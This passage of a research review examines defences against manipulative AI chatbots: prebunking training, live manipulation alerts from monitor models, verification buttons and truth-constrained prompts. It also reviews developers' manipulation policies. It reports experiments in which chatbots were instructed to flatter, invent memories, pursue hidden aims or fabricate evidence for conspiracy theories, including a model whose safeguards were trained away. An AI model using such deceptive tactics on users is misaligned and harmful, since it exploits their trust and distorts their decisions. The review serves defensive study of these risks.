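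The chatbot would persuade 47 people instead of 60, which is about 22% fewer. A 42% reduction in the number of people persuaded would leave 35. The reduction in odds is close to the reduction in people persuaded only when persuasion is rare. If the chatbot persuaded 5 in 100 untrained people, the same odds ratio would mean it persuaded about 3 in 100 trained people, a reduction of 41%. In the experiment, the share persuaded fell from 59.4% to 48.2%, a reduction of 19%.

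Even the 19% doesn't measure how much of the chatbot's influence the training removed, because some people would have donated or picked the promoted hotel anyway. The experiment had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so we don't know how many. If 20% of people would have chosen the promoted hotel without encouragement (it was one of five on the screen), the chatbot added 40 percentage points in the untrained group and about 25 in the trained group. Training would then have removed 38% of its influence.

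### Whether people became more discerning

The tutorial lowered donations to a real charity by about as many percentage points as payments to a manipulative stranger. We can use the measures from signal detection theory to check whether people became more discerning, by counting a donation as a hit and a payment without a cause as a false alarm:

After the video: d′ = 0.70 − (−0.46) = 1.16, and c = −½ (0.70 − 0.46) = −0.12

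After LLMimic: d′ = 0.50 − (−0.64) = 1.14, and c = −½ (0.50 − 0.64) = 0.07

Discrimination hardly changed, while people became more inclined to refuse both requests. Critics found the same pattern in the early studies of *Bad News*. But the groups are so small that the true change in d′ could be a gain or a loss of up to about 0.8, and each person saw only one of the requests. The experiment gives no evidence that training improved discrimination, but it doesn't rule out an improvement.

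Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial may build a general resistance, but they see two encouraging signs. One is the size of the payments. On average, trained donors gave the charity more than untrained donors did ($71.81 versus $62.54), and trained people who paid the manipulative chatbot gave it less than untrained people who paid it ($43.18 versus $60.82). Including people who paid nothing, the average payment to the charity was $50 with training and $47 without, and the average payment to the manipulative chatbot was $11 with training and $20 without. However, only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot, so the difference in how much it received could easily be chance.

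The other sign is that trained people rated the hotel chatbot higher on truthfulness and social responsibility. The researchers interpret this as a more positive view of an ethical recommendation. This is weak evidence, because the truthfulness question was whether people had enough information to decide, and the social responsibility question was what they thought of AI persuasion in general. The hotel chatbot is also a doubtful example of ethical persuasion. Its instructions were to encourage people to pay extra if the promoted hotel exceeded their budget, and in the researchers' own coding, 23% of its sentences counted as "information bias".

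It's also unclear why the training worked, if it did. Self-rated AI literacy was 55.2 out of 70 after the tutorial and 51.4 after the video, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. The groups hardly differed on two of the literacy questions, which were about whether people could notice and prevent AI's influence on their decisions. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups and didn't predict persuasion either. Understanding AI may still help, because people often misjudge their own knowledge.

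Some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted, since a chatbot tried to persuade them minutes after a lesson about persuasive AI. But the comparison may understate what training can do. The video also lowered trust in AI, and in the scenario without a cause, the instructions told both groups to be cautious and warned them that the chatbot might ask for their money. Any effect of training there would be in addition to the effect of that warning.

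### Arguing with a chatbot to build resistance

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to McGuire's method in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*. They built MindFort, a website where a GPT-4o chatbot named Forty pretends to believe a misconception and gets the user to argue against it. In a lesson on dental hygiene, Forty claimed that brushing every day harms tooth enamel. When users disagreed, it asked how they could check the claim and pushed them to find evidence. When one user asked for sources, Forty replied that searching for them would strengthen the user's ability to counter misinformation.

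The researchers analysed results from 61 people. Each took four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature, with a different preparation for each lesson:

- talking to Forty;
- reading an essay that supported the true belief without mentioning the misconceptions;
- writing short refutations of four misconceptions, using outside sources but not AI;
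- no preparation.

The attack was a fixed five-paragraph essay that argued against the true belief and misused citations to look credible. It came immediately after the preparation and used the same four misconceptions. People rated their certainty about the true belief on McGuire's 15-point scale before and after the preparation, and again after the essay. They had practised against a live opponent, but the test was no more interactive than McGuire's in 1961.

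The table shows how many points of certainty people lost on average. The percentages compare each loss after the essay with the loss among people who had no preparation.

| Preparation | Lost after reading the essay | Reduction in that loss | Lost from first rating to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | – | 2.23 |
| Reading | 1.80 | 17% | 0.54 |
| Writing | 1.62 | 26% | 1.64 |
| Chatbot | 0.50 | 77% | 1.35 |

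After the essay, people who had talked to Forty lost significantly less certainty than people who had no preparation (p = .001). The chatbot's advantage over reading (p = .07) and writing (p = .08) was not significant, and neither was an overall test of all four conditions (p = .09).

### Why the adjusted result is doubtful

Szabó and colleagues then adjusted for differences in how easily people are persuaded by comparing each person's loss of certainty after each preparation with their loss after no preparation. On this measure, the chatbot did significantly better than both reading (p = .004) and writing (p = .033), although the overall test again found no difference (p = .64). University of Oulu's *AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* presents this advantage as the study's main result and doesn't mention that it appeared only after the adjustment.

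But the adjustment shouldn't change this comparison at all. Suppose a person loses N points of certainty with no preparation, R after reading and C after talking to the chatbot. The adjusted scores are N − R for reading and N − C for the chatbot, and the difference between them is:

(N − C) − (N − R) = R − C

N cancels out, so the difference is the same as before. Every participant took all four lessons, so comparing each person with themselves already accounted for differences in susceptibility. Something else must have lowered the p-values, such as removing different outliers or using a test that ignored which scores came from the same person.

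The last column of the table suggests that outliers strongly affect the results. People gained 0.24 points of certainty while talking to Forty and lost 0.50 after the essay, so they should have lost 0.26 overall, but the published figure is 1.35. For reading, the same calculation gives a loss of 1.51, but the published figure is 0.54. The researchers removed outliers before the analysis, and if they did so separately for each measure, the averages would come from slightly different sets of people. From the first rating to the last, reading did better than the chatbot, though not significantly.

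In a further analysis that allowed for differences between both people and topics, people lost an estimated 1.72 points without preparation. Preparing with the chatbot reduced this loss by an estimated 0.32 points only (p = .39), and reading reduced it by 0.45 (p = .24). Losses were much larger on exercise and binge drinking than on dental hygiene.

MindFort may well protect people better than no preparation, but there's no good evidence that it works better than an essay or a writing task. Linegar and colleagues likewise found no advantage for a chatbot over an article in their election experiment. Part of the problem may be that Forty was supposed to both threaten people's beliefs and help defend them. Szabó and colleagues think its friendliness made the threat less convincing, and they suggest using two chatbots, one to attack and one to help.

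### What a decisive trial would need

Neither experiment tested whether inoculation protects people from a persuasive chatbot. LLMimic comes closer because its participants faced live chatbots that adapted to them, but its training didn't teach them how to answer persuasive arguments. MindFort taught people this skill but tested them on an essay rather than a chatbot.

| | LLMimic | MindFort | A decisive trial |
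|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How AI learns to persuade | Refuting specific misconceptions | Recognizing and answering persuasion techniques |
| Persuader in the test | Live chatbot | Fixed essay | Live chatbot |
| Arguments in the test | New | Same misconceptions as in training | New |
| Time between training and test | Minutes | None | None for some people, weeks for others |
| Accurate persuasion | Not tested directly | Not tested | Tested alongside misleading persuasion |

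*ImmuniFraug* (2026) describes a useful template for this training. A language model plays a scammer in a live chat, using one of ten types of fraud common in China. It then drops the role, explains how it tried to win the user's trust and asks the user to reflect on their decisions. A version for political persuasion could end each practice conversation by showing people the evidence the chatbot had left out, then have them try again on another subject.

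The trial should compare this training with an unrelated activity of the same length and with a short warning. Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning removed about half of the attitude change, so a 15-minute course would be worth the time only if it protected people better, for longer, or more selectively than a warning does.

The persuader should be a live chatbot that has no information about which preparation a person received. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ensured this by never sending that information to the server that ran their chatbot. A live chatbot can reply to what trained people say, so the trial would show whether their answers hold up. Another group should talk to an AI about a neutral topic, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, so that researchers can measure how much of the persuasion each preparation removes.

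Simulated people wouldn't be a good substitute for human participants. When OpenAI had one AI try to get money from another, it succeeded up to 57% of the time. In Fan and colleagues' adapted version of the task, an AI succeeded 32.4% of the time with untrained human participants.

A trial should have some people face the persuasive chatbot immediately after training and others at least two weeks later, with no test in between that could act as a booster. Both groups should face it without help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI lowered belief in false claims but built no lasting ability to judge claims. A trial that only tested people right after training, or while they still had an assistant, could miss the same lack of lasting skill.

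Most importantly, the chatbot should argue for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others, on questions where the evidence is clear. The misleading version should be able to leave out evidence as well as make false claims. The main outcome would be:

selective protection = reduction in misleading persuasion − reduction in accurate persuasion

Suppose the misleading and accurate versions of a chatbot each move untrained people by 12 points. If training lowers the misleading version's effect to 6 points and the accurate version's to 11, the reductions are 6 points and 1 point, so selective protection is 5 points. If training lowers both effects to 6 points, selective protection is zero, because people have become equally resistant to both versions. A trial with only misleading chatbots would show the same 6-point reduction in both cases.

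Such a trial would have to be large, because selective protection is a difference between two differences. If answers varied as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, about 750 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a selective protection of 4 points. Three preparations, two kinds of persuader and two delays make 12 groups, or about 9,000 people. The trial would also need people for the neutral conversations and extra recruits to cover dropout. Hackenburg and colleagues' study was several times larger. A cheaper first trial could leave out the warning and the delay and test the training on about 3,000 people.

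## Prebunking compared with alerts during the conversation

Prebunking helps in a chatbot conversation only if people still remember the lesson when a manipulative message arrives. Software could instead monitor the conversation and alert people when such a message appears. In two experiments from 2026, live alerts reduced a chatbot's influence. Only one of the experiments also tested prebunking, and it had too few participants to show which method works better.

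### Five manipulative patterns in an ordinary task

In *AI Watchdog*, a team led from the MIT Media Lab had 150 American adults do two tasks with a GPT-4o chatbot. Participants planned a week in Paris, then researched the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. The chatbot sent 28 messages in total. Ten of them, at fixed points, used one of five manipulative patterns as instructed, and the participant then had to make a choice. The last column of the table shows how often people went along with the chatbot, averaged over all groups.

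| Pattern | The chatbot's instruction | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Compliment the person's taste, then make a suggestion | 77.0% |
| Anthropomorphization | Claim a personal memory or sensation, such as the smell of bread | 73.3% |
| Sneaking | Bring up a topic nobody asked about as if it followed naturally | 68.0% |
| Harmful generation | Encourage rich food on holiday, or sharing client names in the presentation | 60.0% |
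| Brand bias | Describe one option warmly and at length, the other in one plain sentence | 29.3% |

The chatbot showed brand bias in the Paris task by favouring a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than its rival. Both hotels were real, and participants could open the listings to compare them.

Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 150 messages without seeing the script. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 messages that were supposed to contain it, and in 2 of the 99 neutral ones. So the chatbot mostly followed its instructions, though some of the manipulation was mild.

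### Four versions of the defence

A second language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, checked each exchange for whether the chatbot had used one of the five patterns, based on short definitions such as "hollow flattery". The researchers picked it from nine candidates after testing each on 90 messages. In that test it agreed with the script 92% of the time, compared with 40% for the worst candidate. In the experiment, its agreement fell to about 80%, mainly because of false alarms.

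A cartoon dog beside the chat delivered the alerts, barking whenever the classifier detected a pattern. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

- The control group had no help.
- The briefing group read definitions of the five patterns before starting.
- The briefing-and-exercise group also wrote an example of a manipulative message.
- The live alert group had no briefing. When the dog barked, it named the suspected pattern and posed a question about the exchange, which people could dismiss.
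- The alert-and-reply group got the same alerts but had to write an answer before they could continue.

Both briefings were technique-based prebunking, and the second was active because it included a writing exercise. The team expected the alerts with a written reply to work best.

### What people chose

The main measure of resistance was compliance, the share of the ten choices in which people took the option the chatbot favoured. People could also flag any message they thought was manipulative. The p-values compare each group's compliance with the control group's and are corrected for multiple comparisons.

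| Group | Compliance | Difference from control | p | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 71.7% | – | – | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | −11.7 points | .073 | 10.0% |
| Briefing and exercise | 59.3% | −12.4 points | .073 | 10.7% |
| Live alert | 53.7% | −18.0 points | .004 | 4.3% |
| Live alert and reply | 63.0% | −8.7 points | .147 | 0.7% |

Only the simple live alert reduced compliance significantly. The effect was clearest in the hotel choice, where 50% of the control group picked the worse-rated, more expensive hotel, compared with 13% of the live alert group. The median participant in every group flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, and flagging did not differ significantly between groups.

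The compliance figures don't show how much of the chatbot's influence the alerts removed, because no group talked to an honest chatbot. The researchers also counted unanswered choices as resistance, and participants left 18% of the choices at the end of the two tasks unanswered. A group that skipped more choices would look better protected than it was.

It's also unclear whether the alerts made people more selective or just more reluctant. The tasks also included choices after neutral messages, but the published results cover only the choices the chatbot tried to steer. If the live alert group also turned down more of the chatbot's harmless suggestions, the alert had the same drawback as a warning that makes people doubt everything.

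### Why 30 people per group can't show that prebunking fails

It would be easy to conclude from the p-values that alerts work and prebunking doesn't. But compliance varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so groups of 30 give an 80% chance of detecting only a large difference:

smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 30) ≈ 14.5 points

The experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true 12-point drop in compliance from a briefing, and less after the correction for multiple comparisons. *AI Watchdog* cautions that a larger sample might settle the prebunking results either way.

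The published averages provide some evidence that prebunking worked. The two briefing groups combined complied about 12 points less than the control group (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 20 points). This calculation combines the groups after the results were known, so it is suggestive at best.

The experiment also does not show that alerts work better than a briefing. Compliance was 6.3 points lower with the simple alert than with the simple briefing, but the interval runs from about 4 points lower with the briefing to 17 points lower with the alert. A trial would need around 175 people per group to detect a six-point difference reliably.

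Conditions were also unusually good for prebunking, because people encountered exactly the five patterns they had read about less than an hour earlier. The briefing would probably have lost much of its effect after a few weeks, while an alert doesn't depend on memory.

### Exposing a chatbot's tactics as it uses them

A larger experiment found a stronger effect from a more explicit kind of alert. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, such as overwork or trusting companies with personal data. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

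About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice told them that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative wording highlighted, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. They could also read a summary of the whole conversation in the corner of the screen.

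On a 0–100 scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The 78% may even be too low, because the researchers offered people topics on which they had given low ratings of belief and confidence. Low ratings tend to move toward the middle when people are asked again, which probably explains some of the change in both groups.

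Smith and colleagues tested neither prebunking nor a warning before the chat, so their experiment doesn't show that DISARM works better than such a warning. The opening notice resembles the disclosures that halved persuasion in other trials, and it may have caused most of the effect, but the experiment tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary only together. The results do show that an intervention that starts after three replies can still prevent most of the change in belief.

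The alerts were also better informed than any real product's could be, because an outside monitor sees only the conversation. DISARM took its tags from a plan that the chatbot had to write before each reply, naming the tactic and incentive it would use.

Smith and colleagues tried to build such a monitor and gave up. When two of them independently labelled 100 replies, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. The two human coders in *AI Watchdog* agreed at 0.78 on whether a message was manipulative, but the chatbot in that study was instructed to use open flattery and invented memories, which are easy to identify. Alerts may therefore be least reliable against the subtle manipulation that people most need help with.

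### Letting people check a claim

Instead of telling people which messages to doubt, a chatbot could give them a way to check what it says. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who put a question to a health chatbot and got false information. One of its claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The chatbot was either more or less conversational, and it came with one of four verification options:

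- no way to check the answer;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a verification button that people had to click before continuing;
- the same button as an option.

People trusted the chatbot more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of the people given an optional verification button used it. Trust fell only among those who clicked it.

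People who choose to check an answer may have been more sceptical from the start, so results from the optional button can't show how much the checking itself helped. The compulsory button is a fairer test because people couldn't choose whether to check. Its drawback is that people would have to click it for every answer, true or false.

Like the EU's AI label, the icon probably failed because it gave no information about the particular answer on the screen. A bark at least singles out one message. Verification can expose a false claim about ginger, but it would not catch a chatbot that makes only accurate claims for one side.

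### Resisting without noticing

In *AI Watchdog*, the live alert group resisted manipulation most but was no more likely to report seeing it. On a 7-point scale, this group rated the presence of manipulative patterns at 3.1 and the control group rated it at 3.5, which was not a significant difference. People flagged the chatbot's invented memories more often than any other pattern (14%), but they still usually took the suggestion that came with them.

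People who did better on a test of telling real news from fake flagged slightly more messages (a correlation of 0.19), but they didn't comply significantly less (a correlation of −0.07).

Other research has also found that helping people recognize persuasion doesn't always help them resist it. In the shopping experiment from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the "Sponsored" label and briefing raised accuracy at detecting promoted products from 17.9% to 35.1%. But the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent made its promotion harder to detect but not more persuasive, as detection fell to 9.5% and sponsored choices to 40.7%.

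Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked what they thought of them. People often saw flattery, politeness and long answers as normal chatbot behaviour. Some recognized a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

Following a chatbot's recommendation after recognizing its trick isn't necessarily a mistake. A traveller can realize that a chatbot has never smelled fresh bread and still want to visit the bakery it recommends. Recognizing a trick gives people a reason to distrust the chatbot, but their choice also depends on what they want and the other options available.

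It's harder to explain how an alert could change choices without making people more aware of manipulation. Perhaps the classifier recognizes the manipulation for them, and people only need a reason to look again just before they choose. A second look was enough when people were choosing hotels, because the ratings and prices were a click away. If so, the alert works like the accuracy prompts that helped people judge headlines.

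People may instead have treated the bark as advice to say no. They would then comply less without thinking any harder, and they would also turn down good suggestions when the dog barked by mistake. Researchers could test this by making the dog bark at random after neutral messages. They might already be able to get a first answer from the false alarms in the existing data.

The measures may also have missed some of people's awareness of manipulation. Flagging was optional, and people had little reason to flag a message after an alert had already marked it. But the average person in the live alert group saw about 13 alerts and still rated manipulation as more absent than present. Many of them may not have considered a compliment or an unrequested tip to be manipulation.

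The team suggests that a simple alert works through quick, intuitive judgement, while having to write a reply uses up attention that people need for the decision. People may also talk themselves into a choice when they have to explain it, and the alert-and-reply group followed the brand-bias steer most often. These are guesses, since the experiment didn't measure attention or effort. The difference between the two alert groups could also be due to chance (p = .194).

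In the DISARM experiment, awareness and resistance rose together. People with the interface rated the advice as more biased (5.6 versus 4.3 out of 7) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 versus 5.0). But only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, while 28.4% disputed what it said and 40.5% showed no resistance. Some of the messages that showed no resistance came before the first notice. People who wrote more messages without resistance moved further toward the chatbot's aim, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

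The same experiment hints that learning of a chatbot's hidden aim during the conversation reduces people's intention to follow its advice more than learning of it at the end. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked again whether they planned to act on the advice. In the control group, the average answer fell from 4.2 to 3.6 out of 7, which was still higher than the DISARM group's rating before this explanation (3.2). Timing may not explain the whole difference, because people may have wanted to stay consistent with their first answer, and DISARM had shown its users specific examples.

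### The costs of live alerts

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in everyday use than they were in the experiment. The average person in the live alert group got 8.7 correct alerts and 4.1 false ones, so about a third of the barks were wrong. (The human coders found very little unplanned manipulation in the neutral messages, so few of these alarms can have been right by accident.) That rate was tolerable because more than a third of the chatbot's messages were manipulative. Suppose only 5 in 100 messages were, and the classifier still caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 23% of the rest:

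correct alerts = 5 × 0.87 ≈ 4

false alerts = 95 × 0.23 ≈ 22

About five in six alerts would then be false. Users would soon learn to ignore the alerts, or would start to distrust a chatbot that was treating them fairly.

Even accurate alerts lose their effect if people see them too often. Research on computer security warnings has found that people stop responding to repeated ones, although varying their appearance slows this. Both alert experiments lasted a single session, so neither could measure whether people would stop responding to the alerts over time.

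People may also ignore alerts that interrupt them. *AI Watchdog* cites a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded security messages much less when the messages came at a quieter moment than when they interrupted another task. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 early users, who found a permanent panel of detected tactics overwhelming and mostly ignored it. The researchers replaced the panel with a simpler summary that people could open when they wanted, and gave people time to finish reading before the first notice appeared. They also worry that alerts could reassure people that it's safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when the better choice might be to leave.

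Finally, people have to trust the monitor, because it reads every message. In one survey, 82% of respondents rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The MIT team wants such software to run on the user's own device, but its prototype sent conversations to a model that the researchers hosted. A company that collected this data could learn which users are easiest to persuade.

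A monitor's mistakes can mislead people too. Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Facts*, studied a wearable device that checks facts during a live conversation and nudges the wearer. It can help people tell true from false, but according to *AI Watchdog*, it can also turn them away from accurate information when it makes a mistake. Someone could design a monitor to do this on purpose, for instance by having it warn only about a competitor's products. The MIT team calls its own tool "a second layer of persuasion" and argues that independent auditors should check the monitor as well as the chatbot.

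## Safeguards in the model and how they compare with user defences

Safeguards in the model limit what a chatbot will argue regardless of who is using it, whereas warnings, training and alerts work only if users respond to them. In experiments on conspiracy theories, instructing a chatbot to use only accurate information reduced its ability to mislead people by about 60% and barely reduced its ability to correct them. But this safeguard protects people only if the chatbot's operator keeps it in place, and it does little against one-sided arguments built from true facts.

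### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. They then exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, with similar shares in each experiment.

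The table shows how far belief moved on average.

| Experiment | Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o, accurate information only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 (1,272 people across four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
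| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow its instructions to promote the theories.

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no clear difference, because GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Arguing against the theory had an advantage only in the largest shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

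People showed little sign of noticing that the chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) but did not rate it as more biased. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more when it promoted the theory.

People were more careful about what they would share. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theory, each raised that share by less than 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may hold back because a false post could embarrass them. This gives some protection against the spread of rumours, but it doesn't protect people from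 making bad decisions in private.

### How the accuracy rule worked

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The rise in belief when it argued for the theory shrank by 62%, from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when it argued against the theory did not change significantly.

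These are the figures needed to calculate selective protection, the reduction in misleading persuasion minus the reduction in accurate persuasion:

selective protection = (11.9 − 4.6) − (12.9 − 11.0) = 5.4 points

The true value is between roughly 1 and 9 points, according to the published intervals. No trial of a warning or a training course has produced a comparable figure.

The calculation compares separately recruited samples instead of randomly assigned groups, and people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. But the chatbot was good at talking people in the third experiment out of a theory, so they were probably not just harder to persuade.

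The rule worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it should have promoted the theory, the model did not really try. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. Together these two changes account for almost all of the result:

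0.852 × (0.64 × 11.9) − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.4 points

Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model failing to argue its assigned side, but the weaker arguments seem to have mattered about as much. On the same figures, either change alone would have left an effect of about 8 points.

### Refusing, or arguing the other side

GPT-5.2 had permission to invent evidence, like the other models in the fourth experiment, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It refused in 16% and argued against the theory in 63%. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among people who were meant to hear a case for it. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

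Refusing leaves people's beliefs unchanged, whereas a chatbot that argues the other side changes them. This is good when the theory is false but harmful when the theory is true and the model argues against it. The risk was small here because the fact-check rated only 2% of the theories true. It would be larger if the theory were an accusation against a government or company and nobody had yet investigated it properly.

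OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and all four of these models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current ones behave. It does show that a capable model can resist such instructions. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they gave 13 models hidden objectives in 1,000 invented conversations, with another AI playing the user. Four of the five most capable models they could rank, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the four most manipulative. GPT-5.4 was the exception. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which might have favoured GPT-5.4, and tests with simulated users can't measure how much real people would be affected.

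### Correcting people afterwards

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory then read that the chatbot might have lied. They also talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also gave the correction to people whose chatbot had argued against the theory, and these people kept their improved beliefs. This suggests that the correction doesn't simply make people reject anything an AI has told them. So a correction that checks particular claims can undo misleading persuasion without undoing accurate persuasion.

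Correcting beliefs this well would be hard outside an experiment. The correcting chatbot had the whole conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, and the correction began within minutes. A person who talks to a dishonest chatbot usually has no reason to ask for a correction, and the chatbot's operator has no reason to offer one. The researchers also didn't test whether the corrected beliefs lasted.

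### What these safeguards miss

Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points under the accuracy rule. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. A chatbot can mislead with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering, for example by presenting a suspicious coincidence and leaving out its ordinary explanation.

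The problem is worse in politics, where both sides usually have plenty of facts to choose from. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot shifted people's views on British policies by 12.6 points, although 95.7% of its claims were accurate. If every claim contributed equally, removing the inaccurate ones would have reduced the effect by only about half a point. Requiring the chatbot to mention the best evidence against its position might reduce the effect more, but these experiments did not test that.

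Fact-checking also misses tactics that don't depend on factual claims. In Yue and colleagues' conversations, flattering feedback and hidden aims were among the most common forms of manipulation. Invented facts were fairly rare, but the simulated user's resistance fell about three times as much for each extra point of fabrication as for each extra point of flattering feedback.

A safeguard's value depends on who controls it as well as what it covers. The accuracy rule in the third experiment was part of the system prompt, the instructions that a deployer (the business or campaign running the chatbot) writes for the model. Such a rule is easy to add, but a dishonest deployer can leave it out. To protect people from dishonest deployers, the developer has to build the rule into the model or enforce it on its own servers, where a deployer's instructions can't override it. GPT-5.2's behaviour came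 from the model itself, since its instructions were to do the opposite.

Developers lose even this control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run with any instructions they like, and retrain to remove safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that further training can also make even a small open model considerably more persuasive. Closed models can lose their safeguards too. The GPT-4o in the first experiment was a closed model, but the research organization FAR.AI had trained away nearly all of its safeguards.

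### What developers have committed to

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have policies on manipulation, but the policies are much less specific than those on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the tests and safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. It used to include persuasion among its severe risks, but OpenAI removed it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now handles persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion does not fit the last condition well because opinions drift back and corrections can work. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had dropped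 a strength of the original framework that other companies' frameworks lacked.

OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators that explains how it meets its obligations under California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with election interference as an example. It describes three levels of dangerous capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. Relying on monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, which show up as patterns across many accounts, but tests before release could still be useful. Costello and colleagues found a large difference between GPT-5.2 and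 other publicly available models by giving them all the same instructions, and a developer could run the same comparison on each new model before releasing it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for model behaviour, prohibits targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's own rules outrank a deployer's instructions, which outrank a user's. The company rewrote the document in 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found its red lines unchanged and its order of authority essentially the same. Some further principles, such as openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, bind only OpenAI's own products, though the company encourages outside deployers to follow them.

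Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm is likely to result. Google would then have to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. Google calls the threshold exploratory. To apply it, Google DeepMind (2026) measures how well a model manipulates people when told to and how often it does so without explicit instructions.

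Google recommends only moderate security against theft of a highly manipulative model, because the harm would develop slowly and because "social defenses" could work against large-scale misuse. The trials of warnings give some support for relying on users' defences, but they covered only single conversations with people who had just read the warning. They are weak evidence that such defences would work against a stolen model used on millions of people.

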